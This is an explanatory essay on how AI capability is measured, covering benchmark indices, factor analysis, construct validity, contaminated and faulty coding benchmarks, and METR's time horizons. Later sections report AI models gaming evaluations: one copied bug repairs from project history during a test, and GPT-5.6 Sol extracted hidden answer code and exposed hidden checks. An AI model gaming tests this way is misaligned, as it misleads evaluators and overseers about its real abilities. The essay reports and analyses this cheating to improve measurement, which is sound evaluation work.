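The Epoch Capabilities Index treats each whole benchmark as a single item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(-α(C - D))). The same formula lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test.

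| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 27% |
| Model Y | not tested | 50% |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0 and both slopes to 1, Model X's score of 73 per cent on that benchmark implies a capability of 1. Its 27 per cent on the hard benchmark then implies a difficulty of 2 for that benchmark. Y scored 50 per cent there, so its capability is also 2, and the formula predicts that it will score 88 per cent on the easy benchmark. This quick-probe argument works only because X took both tests and because the formula assumes that the same capability matters for each.

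The real calculation finds all the values at once, choosing the ones that make the errors as small as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. Since the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, to see whether it would give useful results. On average, the single number explained 71 per cent of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent for those with more than 40. But they had used the same scores to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties, so the figures measure how well one number summarizes known results, not how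 well it predicts new ones.

A better test used METR's time horizons, where a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating a capability score, which combined many benchmarks, to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60 per cent of the models, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75 by itself, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. Some of these comparisons involved only a few models, but they are evidence for combining many tests rather than relying on one.

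The index also seems to reflect more than Epoch's particular choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fitted a one-ability model to a different mix of benchmarks and ranked 74 AI models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Still, the index is general only across the kinds of task it includes, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (those a model carries out in many steps using tools), knowledge and writing. Epoch AI says highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain.

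A ten-point difference on Epoch's index has no fixed practical meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the index to an outside quantity such as time, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. The intervals depend on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

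### The component that looks like Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance and was essentially a general average, since its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The other components were mostly indistinguishable from noise, though the second had borderline statistical significance.

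That component had positive weights for tasks such as operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights for understanding video and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness." Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test involving images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models tended to do better.

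These percentages need some caution. Most models hadn't taken most of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases. This can strengthen whatever pattern already dominates. The remaining half of the variance includes noise, so it doesn't necessarily reflect hidden abilities.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A quick test is far more informative in the deep world, because in the contingent world a model may have made no progress on a task its developer never worked on.

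Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't automatically become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A stronger test would check whether scores still follow the general component on a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what models saw in training.

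### High correlations and uneven abilities

Even a very strong general factor doesn't show that any one model is equally good at every kind of task. Suppose testers give eight models three kinds of task, each scored out of 100, and people average 50 on all of them.

| Model | Size | Coding | Mathematics | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| B | Small | 20 | 40 | 15 |
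| C | Small | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| D | Small | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| E | Large | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| F | Large | 60 | 80 | 35 |
| G | Large | 80 | 60 | 35 |
| H | Large | 80 | 80 | 25 |

Across the eight models, every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component accounts for 87 per cent of the variance. Yet model H is 30 points better than people at coding and mathematics and 25 points worse at picture puzzles. The correlations don't show this gap because they don't depend on the average score on each task. Adding 50 points to every puzzle score would leave all the correlations unchanged but make H nearly as good at puzzles as at coding. The jaggedness index would change, because it compares each model with people.

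The table also shows how a general factor can arise when all abilities improve with model size. The correlation between any two tasks is zero among the four small models and zero among the four large ones. Tasks correlate across the two groups combined only because the large models are better at everything. For a new large model, the best prediction of its mathematics score is 70 whether it scores 60 or 80 in coding, so the coding score helps only a tester who doesn't know the model's size.

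Correlations like these let a tester expect another large model to score about 30 on puzzles, higher than the small models. But she can predict that level only because other models have already been tested on the puzzles. Otherwise, she couldn't tell from the coding and mathematics scores whether to expect 30 or 70. This limits the quick-probe argument most on kinds of task that nobody has tested, which is where people would like to use it.

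Real models have tended to grow larger over time while their training data and methods have improved. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods with few shared results will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It is more useful to ask how much of the general factor remains among models of similar age or size.

### Why two tests of "economic" benchmarks disagree

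Zhu tried to answer this for models released over a shorter period. He used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which gives all models the same benchmarks under the same conditions. Four of the twelve benchmarks he kept were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. The others covered subjects such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. His main analysis used the 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve. (Running the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two configurations.)

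A general factor explained most of the variance in scores on the twelve benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent, equal to the variance of 9.53 benchmarks, whereas random numbers would rarely exceed 1.79. The second accounted for the variance of 0.91 benchmarks, below the 1.57 that random numbers could produce, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu still extracted three, because a single factor would by definition account for all the common variance, and the leading factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of that variance.

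Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. When Zhu removed the part of every score that release date could predict, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6 per cent. This just missed the threshold of 15 points that he had set before the analysis, so he reported a failed prediction. But the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, which is too wide to tell whether the adjustment matters a little or a lot. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are generally better.

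He then tested in two ways whether the four economic benchmarks measure something the others don't. His structural test used parallel analysis to look for a separate factor that mainly affected those four, and found none. His predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. If a few factors predict those scores better than a single average does, the average leaves out useful information.

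| Basis for predicting an economic benchmark | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% | 0.43 |

The three factors predicted better than the average did, and a 95 per cent interval for the improvement excluded zero. This suggested that one number wasn't enough for prediction, even though the structural test suggested that there was only one ability.

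The two results are compatible because the structural test is much harder to pass. A group of benchmarks gets its own factor only if the benchmarks share enough extra variance to stand out from random noise, which is difficult with 96 configurations. A prediction can improve even when the extra variance is small. Zhu also found that the three factors predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the information missing from the average isn't specifically economic.

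The average predicts surprisingly well, far better than release date and scale, so the agreement between benchmarks can't all come from newer or larger models being better at everything. The advantage of three factors is small by comparison. It appeared with two linear methods but reversed with two based on decision trees, although the tree methods were less accurate overall.

These predictions are easier than the ones a quick-probe argument usually requires. Zhu's method learned from other models' scores on the missing benchmark, so the task was new only for the model being predicted. The method could also use the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that he didn't run the harder test of leaving out all four at once. For people choosing between models, he recommends comparing those released at about the same time, because a ranking of models released months apart largely follows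 their release dates.

### Separating size from ability

Release date is a rough substitute for a model's size, which the developers of most frontier models don't publish. For openly available models, the number of *parameters*, the adjustable values inside a model, is usually known. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 such models on 19 sets of short reasoning problems, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them.

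The average correlation between problem sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor explained 72 per cent of the common variance, and parameter count explained nearly half of the variation in that factor. Kearns concluded that this kind of general factor is mostly a proxy for model size and that it is a mistake to treat it as an ability.

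In his alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, each ability depends on the logarithm of the parameter count plus whatever is particular to the AI model, and each score depends on the abilities plus measurement error. It also uses a logistic curve, as item response theory does, instead of a straight line. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared. Two factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent of the common variance, and a third for 14 per cent. The largest affected simple counting and parsing, the second affected tasks such as recognizing sarcasm, and the third affected problems that require keeping track of many steps.

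When Kearns kept the logistic curve but left size out, he got almost the same split of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so including size doesn't explain the change. The finding of one dominant factor rather than several therefore seems to have depended on the assumption that scores rise in a straight line with ability.

Kearns also tested his model's predictions by leaving out one problem set at a time and fitting the abilities to the others. He then used those abilities and the lower 80 per cent of scores on the missing set to predict the top 20 per cent. This resembles forecasting a stronger AI system's results from those of weaker ones. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for one based on principal components and 3.56 for one based on parameter count alone. The difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single problem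 set.

Parameter count alone predicted scores much less accurately than either, which suggests that the general factor reflects more than size. Part of it may still come from other improvements that raise scores across tests, such as better training data, which can let a small model beat a larger one. Kearns's data come from open models on a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, so his results may not apply to the frontier systems of late 2026.

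### Profiles of demands and abilities

Factor analysis and the Epoch index both judge a model by comparison with others, so their results can change when the set of models or benchmarks changes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by first describing what each item requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves.

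A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. They then gave the items to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale from how its success changed as the demands rose. In their simplified example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. Comparing averages would miss this, since the system's average ability is higher than the average demand.

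Test designers often make benchmarks harder by adding more work to each item, and the rating for amount of work accounts for this. Getting ten easy additions all right takes no more mathematical skill than getting one right, but a system that gets each right 95 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. A tester who looked only at the total score might conclude that the system can't do arithmetic.

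Zhou and colleagues also report that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. Some contain few items at certain levels of the ability they are meant to test, and some require other abilities. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Training them to reason in steps improved their logical and mathematical reasoning and, less predictably, their social understanding.

To predict results on individual items, the researchers trained a separate program on the demand ratings and each model's past results. It beat programs that used the text of the items without the ratings. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that weren't in its training data, so this is some of the most relevant evidence on generalizing from a few tests. Comparing a model's ability profile directly with an item's demands gives a simple explanation of a failure, but Zhou and colleagues found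 that the trained program predicted results better.

The rubrics also describe difficulty in terms that people understand, and models can fail for reasons that no rubric covers. The question about walking or driving to a car wash would presumably rate low on most scales, yet most models in the test described earlier got it wrong. A profile can predict such a failure only if somebody has already identified what makes the question hard for models.

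Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare the approach to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which predicts her next jump better than knowing that she cleared 85 per cent of her attempts at unspecified heights. They profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities, including memory, planning and social understanding, and asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their work.

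The systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families, as in the invented table, where models share the same weaknesses. The levels are only a rough comparison with people, because the researchers set them by intuition, with level 1 as something most adults could do and level 5 as something only a small minority could.

The workplace study also lacks the main advantage of the high-jump analogy. Employees rated how much each ability matters, not how much of it a task requires, so the resulting score doesn't show whether a system meets the task's requirements. Suppose the score is a weighted average of three abilities, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A system at levels 5, 5 and 1 gets 4.2, while one at 4, 4 and 4 gets 4.0. If the job needs at least level 3 in every ability, the first system fails despite its higher score, and the second succeeds.

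Prunty and colleagues recognize this limit and recommend using the scores to choose which systems to try out, not to replace the trial. They also checked that their method could recover known abilities from simulated agents, which tests the statistics but can't show how well a suitability score predicts the quality of real work.

### What a test score is supposed to measure

All these methods produce numbers with names such as "general capability" or "reasoning", and readers can infer more from the name than the number supports. A *construct* is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Zhu notes that only 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

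Psychologists traditionally look for two kinds of evidence that a test measures a particular ability. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability agree, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark also does well on others. *Discriminant validity* means that they agree less with tests of different abilities. Kearns explains that if a mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with history trivia as with other mathematics benchmarks, there would be no evidence that it measured anything specifically mathematical. Epoch's median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across categories are good convergent evidence but only weak discriminant evidence.

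A *nomological network* is a theory of how abilities relate to each other and to test results. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the idea in 1955. A network for reasoning might predict that models good at logical puzzles are also good at planning, and that memory helps with both. Researchers compare the predicted relations with real scores and revise the test or the theory if they don't match.

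In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben prefers the nomological account to two others. The *causal* account requires that an ability exist inside the system and cause its scores. He thinks this is too hard to establish for language models, because researchers have so far traced the internal mechanisms only of narrow behaviours such as addition. The *inferential* account requires that the evidence justify a particular use of a score, but it does little to clarify what a contested term such as "reasoning" means.

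He proposes starting with Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities fit together. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. A benchmark of only number sequences would test just one of the tasks that make up reasoning.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is a theory of human abilities, and there is no established equivalent for language models. There is also direct evidence that it doesn't transfer well to them. Kearns describes a study of 591 models in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac sorted benchmark tasks into the theory's abilities but couldn't find an acceptable fit. The results instead fitted a general factor affecting every task, along with a factor that mixed reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

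Freiesleben accepts that the eventual theory for language models may differ from the one for humans. He still thinks the human theory is a sensible place to start, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they do for other people. On this view, a poor fit is useful because it shows which expectations about reasoning don't hold for models. He also answers an older complaint that psychologists have never managed to define their terms precisely through such networks. He points out that it is difficult to give the same people dozens of tests, but easy to do so with a language model.

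Kearns prefers to build a theory from benchmark results. He argues that psychologists' theories and methods will mislead researchers unless they allow for what is peculiar to models, such as the effect of size. But in his own study, changing the assumed curve changed the abilities he found, so researchers who start from the data risk naming patterns that come from their method. Starting from human theory also has a risk, which is looking for abilities that models don't have. Checking predictions on new tasks would help with both problems.

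Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state which theory of capability they are using, though they don't think any single theory is correct for every purpose. Reporting an average already assumes one theory, in which every question is equally informative and mistakes are random. Another theory is that capability consists of separate skills. To work out 3 + 4 - 1, for instance, a system needs both addition and subtraction, so a correct answer is evidence of both. If a problem can be solved in two ways, a correct answer shows only that the system can probably use at least one of them.

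An explicit theory also lets a tester calculate how strongly a correct answer indicates that a system has the necessary skills. Suppose a system with the skills answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and one without them guesses correctly 20 per cent of the time. If the tester first considers the two cases equally likely, one correct answer raises the probability that the system has the skills to 82 per cent, and five raise it to more than 99.9 per cent.

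This holds only if each answer provides independent evidence. Jo and Wilson argue that language models' answers often don't, because changes in wording, settings or context can shift performance systematically. A system that lacks the skills but has found a shortcut for one way of phrasing the question may get all five right or all five wrong. In the extreme case, the other four answers provide no further evidence, and the probability stays at 82 per cent.

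## Test items that are too few, known in advance or gamed

The school examiner's pupils had prepared only his three usual subjects, so asking a hundred more questions on those subjects wouldn't have made their answers a fair sample of what they knew. Shieber's calculation fails in this case because it assumes that nobody can prepare for the questions.

The same examiner could also misjudge his pupils if they had memorized his exact questions, if they looked up the answers when he wasn't watching, or if his answer key contained mistakes. Tests of language models have all these problems, and fixing one often leaves the others.

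### Training for the examined subjects

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmarks lose much of their value once developers optimize for them. Record scores bring publications and press attention, so developers choose training data and methods that raise the scores. In one experiment he describes, extra training on the practice portions of question-answering and reading datasets doubled the models' performance, while training on some benchmarks lowered results on others. Psychologists know the same problem from IQ tests, where coaching raises people's scores on the parts they practise but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks.

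Suppose a benchmark covers 5 per cent of a task domain, and a model succeeds on 40 per cent of tasks, both on the benchmark and in the rest of the domain. Its developer trains it on tasks similar to the benchmark's until it scores 90 per cent there, and its success rate in the rest of the domain rises to 45 per cent. The benchmark score rises by 50 points, but the success rate across the whole domain rises by only about 7.

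The examiner would have to ask about different subjects to reveal the problem, because the pupils could also answer new questions on the same subjects. But the training isn't wasted if the developer's customers work mainly on the 5 per cent that the benchmark covers, because for them the improvement is as large as it looks.

### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* means that a benchmark's items or answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its bugs come from popular open-source projects whose code and repairs are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 prompted each model about every item over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 could see the official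 repair, another model checked the cases of strong contamination to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models could reproduce the official repair, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of both the problem and the repair from an item's identification number alone.

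This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the items, but it doesn't show how many points that was worth. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items, 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The automatic checks for one of these items require a setting called "edit_only", which the problem doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that a later version of the software may have such a setting. The effect of contamination could be larger than 6.2 points, since remembering a repair also helps on fair items, or smaller, since a model can sometimes guess what the checks require.

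### Checks that reject correct repairs

A test item can be faulty even if no model has seen it before. OpenAI audited the 138 items that o3, an earlier model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the checks required details that the problem didn't specify. For example, one set of checks looks for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the checks tested for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

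The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to items that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty items are 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover 362 of the items. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of invalid items at 5 to 10 per cent. The estimates may differ partly because of different standards, since an expert who knows a project's habits can sometimes work out what a vague description requires.

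If no model could pass the 82 faulty items, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the audit, so models had little left to gain on the sound items. Near that limit, a model can outscore its rivals by having memorised more of the official repairs. The same faults would matter much less when comparing a model that scores 20 per cent with one that scores 50. A benchmark can therefore be useful for years and become misleading only when models score highly on it.

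OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

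Some of these faults raise scores, because the checks are so thin that incomplete repairs pass. But thin checks can't explain the best results. By the lower count, 531 tasks are sound and about 30 are broken mainly because of thin checks. A model that passed all of these and no others would score about 77 per cent, yet the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The leading model must therefore have passed at least about 26 tasks where the instructions were misleading or incomplete, or the checks too strict. It may have guessed what the checks required, remembered it from training or found it during the test.

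### Answers found during the test

Some models find answers during tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, Cursor, which makes programming tools and a competing model, tried to measure the effect. Cursor found that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieving the repair from a project's history or the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

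If 63 per cent of the model's successes were retrieved, retrieval accounts for about 55 of its 87 points. Had it been unable to solve any of those items itself, its score without copying would have been about 32 per cent. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently produce a passing repair for about three quarters of the items it had copied. Some of those repairs may have come from memory, and the calculation assumes that the model still solved everything it had solved unaided before. Even so, copying an answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't work it out.

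Sealing the test off from the web and the project's history also changes what it measures. Working programmers use both all the time, and a model that uses them well has a valuable skill. Copying the finished repair is a problem because no finished repair will exist when somebody brings the model a new bug.

### The time horizon and its longest tasks

Both the small number of items and the difficulty of scoring cheating affect METR's time horizon, which has become one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the model usually takes much less.

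METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then fits the same kind of curve as item response theory, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the length of the task, the probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^(-β(log₂h - log₂t)))

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the model succeeds on 73 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 27 per cent of four-hour tasks.

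METR reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. But its reliability varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. According to METR, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly.

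In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But only five of the tasks last 16 hours or more. If a model could always do half of all tasks of that length and never the other half, and METR drew five of them independently, the model would solve at least four 19 per cent of the time and at most one equally often. Two equally capable models could therefore easily get very different results.

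The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that, given the assumed curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. It also suggests that low accuracy on tasks of two to four hours might reflect Anthropic's reluctance to train on cybersecurity. If so, the apparent limit on task length is partly a weakness in cybersecurity. A reply to the post objects that the estimates also rest on a six-year trend and on similar trends in other data. Those trends are good evidence that horizons have been growing, but they don't make the estimate for any one new model more precise. METR says that its results are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solve more of the suite. Correcting one mistake in its method reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent.

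### Three horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its interim submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden checks.

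A model's score depends on how the tester counts such attempts. Suppose a model solves three long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those four tasks, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. This choice affects METR's horizon much more, because a few results on the longest tasks determine where the fitted curve falls to 50 per cent.

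| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as failure understates what the model can do if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could on SWE-Bench Pro. Counting it as success measures how often the model passes the checks, honestly or not. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

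METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and says the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The harness can change a score even without cheating. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A general factor supports this kind of inference, though here it depends on scores from the company whose model METR was testing.

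METR has since replaced the figures with results from a longer set of tasks, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

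The new tests also include work that a program can't easily check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a week of research that depends on judgement.

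### Private, new and rotating items

Keeping test items private helps protect against contamination, but testers still have to send the items to the model. METR therefore runs its private tasks only through services that keep no data. Privacy doesn't prevent cheating during the test, as when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code. It can also hide scoring mistakes, because outsiders can't inspect the items. Reviewers were able to find faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could compare each problem with its checks and its official repair.

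OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write programming tests from scratch instead of adapting old bug reports. It also points to GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, where experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. A human reviewer can accept a correct solution that automatic checks would reject for using the wrong name, though human review is much more expensive.

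Testers can also generate new questions automatically. Fodor cites SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4 got 65 per cent of physics questions right when the questions were public and fixed, but only 26 per cent when a program generated them. He takes the drop as a sign of extensive contamination, though some of it could have occurred because the generated questions were harder, for instance if they needed more calculation. Fodor also warns that changing the numbers in a question isn't enough, since a model can learn the form of the questions as well as the answers. It would then do well on new questions of the same form.

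Regularly replacing the items limits what developers can learn about them, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' time horizons on METR's original suite and on the enlarged one. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that rate, a model with eight times another's horizon on the old suite would have about twelve times its horizon on the new one. Someone who joined the two series without a correction could mistake the change in tasks for faster progress.

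To connect an old test with a new one, evaluators have to run the same models on both. Costa estimates that, under his assumptions, it would take roughly 23 to 31 models to detect a 10 per cent departure from a simple shift in scores. Few testing programmes could run that many models often. In his sample of evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme, so those 52 can't independently check each other.

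### Gains on tests and gains at work

Fodor concludes that benchmark scores aren't a reliable sign of general ability, even when the test items are private. He sees no evidence that language models need deep insight to solve the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, though people may. The benchmark checks only the final answer, so a model could reach it by a method that fails on other problems. He also cites studies in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

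Fodor's objection to FrontierMath is sound and also applies to keystone sets. But a model that solves problems differently from people might still solve a wide range of them, and only its results on new tasks can show whether it can. His evidence comes from models available by early 2025. Newer models have done well on some tests that they couldn't have seen. For example, British government testers spent five months building a simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

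OpenAI's records of its own research are more useful for judging everyday work, because they cover tasks that staff assign to get them done. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the company's programming agents complete 46% of short research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
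|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on real tasks doubled, which would not be expected if benchmark gains came only from preparing for benchmarks. But the time horizon on these tasks is far shorter than on METR's. Fitting METR's curve to the two figures in each column gives a horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in autumn, about seven months later. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, where the latest horizon is about a working week.

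These estimates are crude, and the first extends the curve to tasks shorter than any in the table. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they moved to harder tasks, the real gain was larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) similarly concludes from OpenAI and Google data that the tasks AI can do in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

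METR gives several reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that success rates drop substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole. The times also aren't directly comparable, because the people METR hires are new to each task, while a company's own staff already know the project. A benchmark horizon of a week is therefore consistent with a much shorter horizon at OpenAI, and is not a sound basis for predicting it.

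The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring model training and 72 per cent when answering technical questions, but only 29 per cent when building environments for training and testing, and 25 per cent when writing code to run finished models. So a researcher who knew only how long a task would take a person would have little idea whether an agent could do it.

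## A small set of puzzles as a test of general intelligence: the ARC-AGI series

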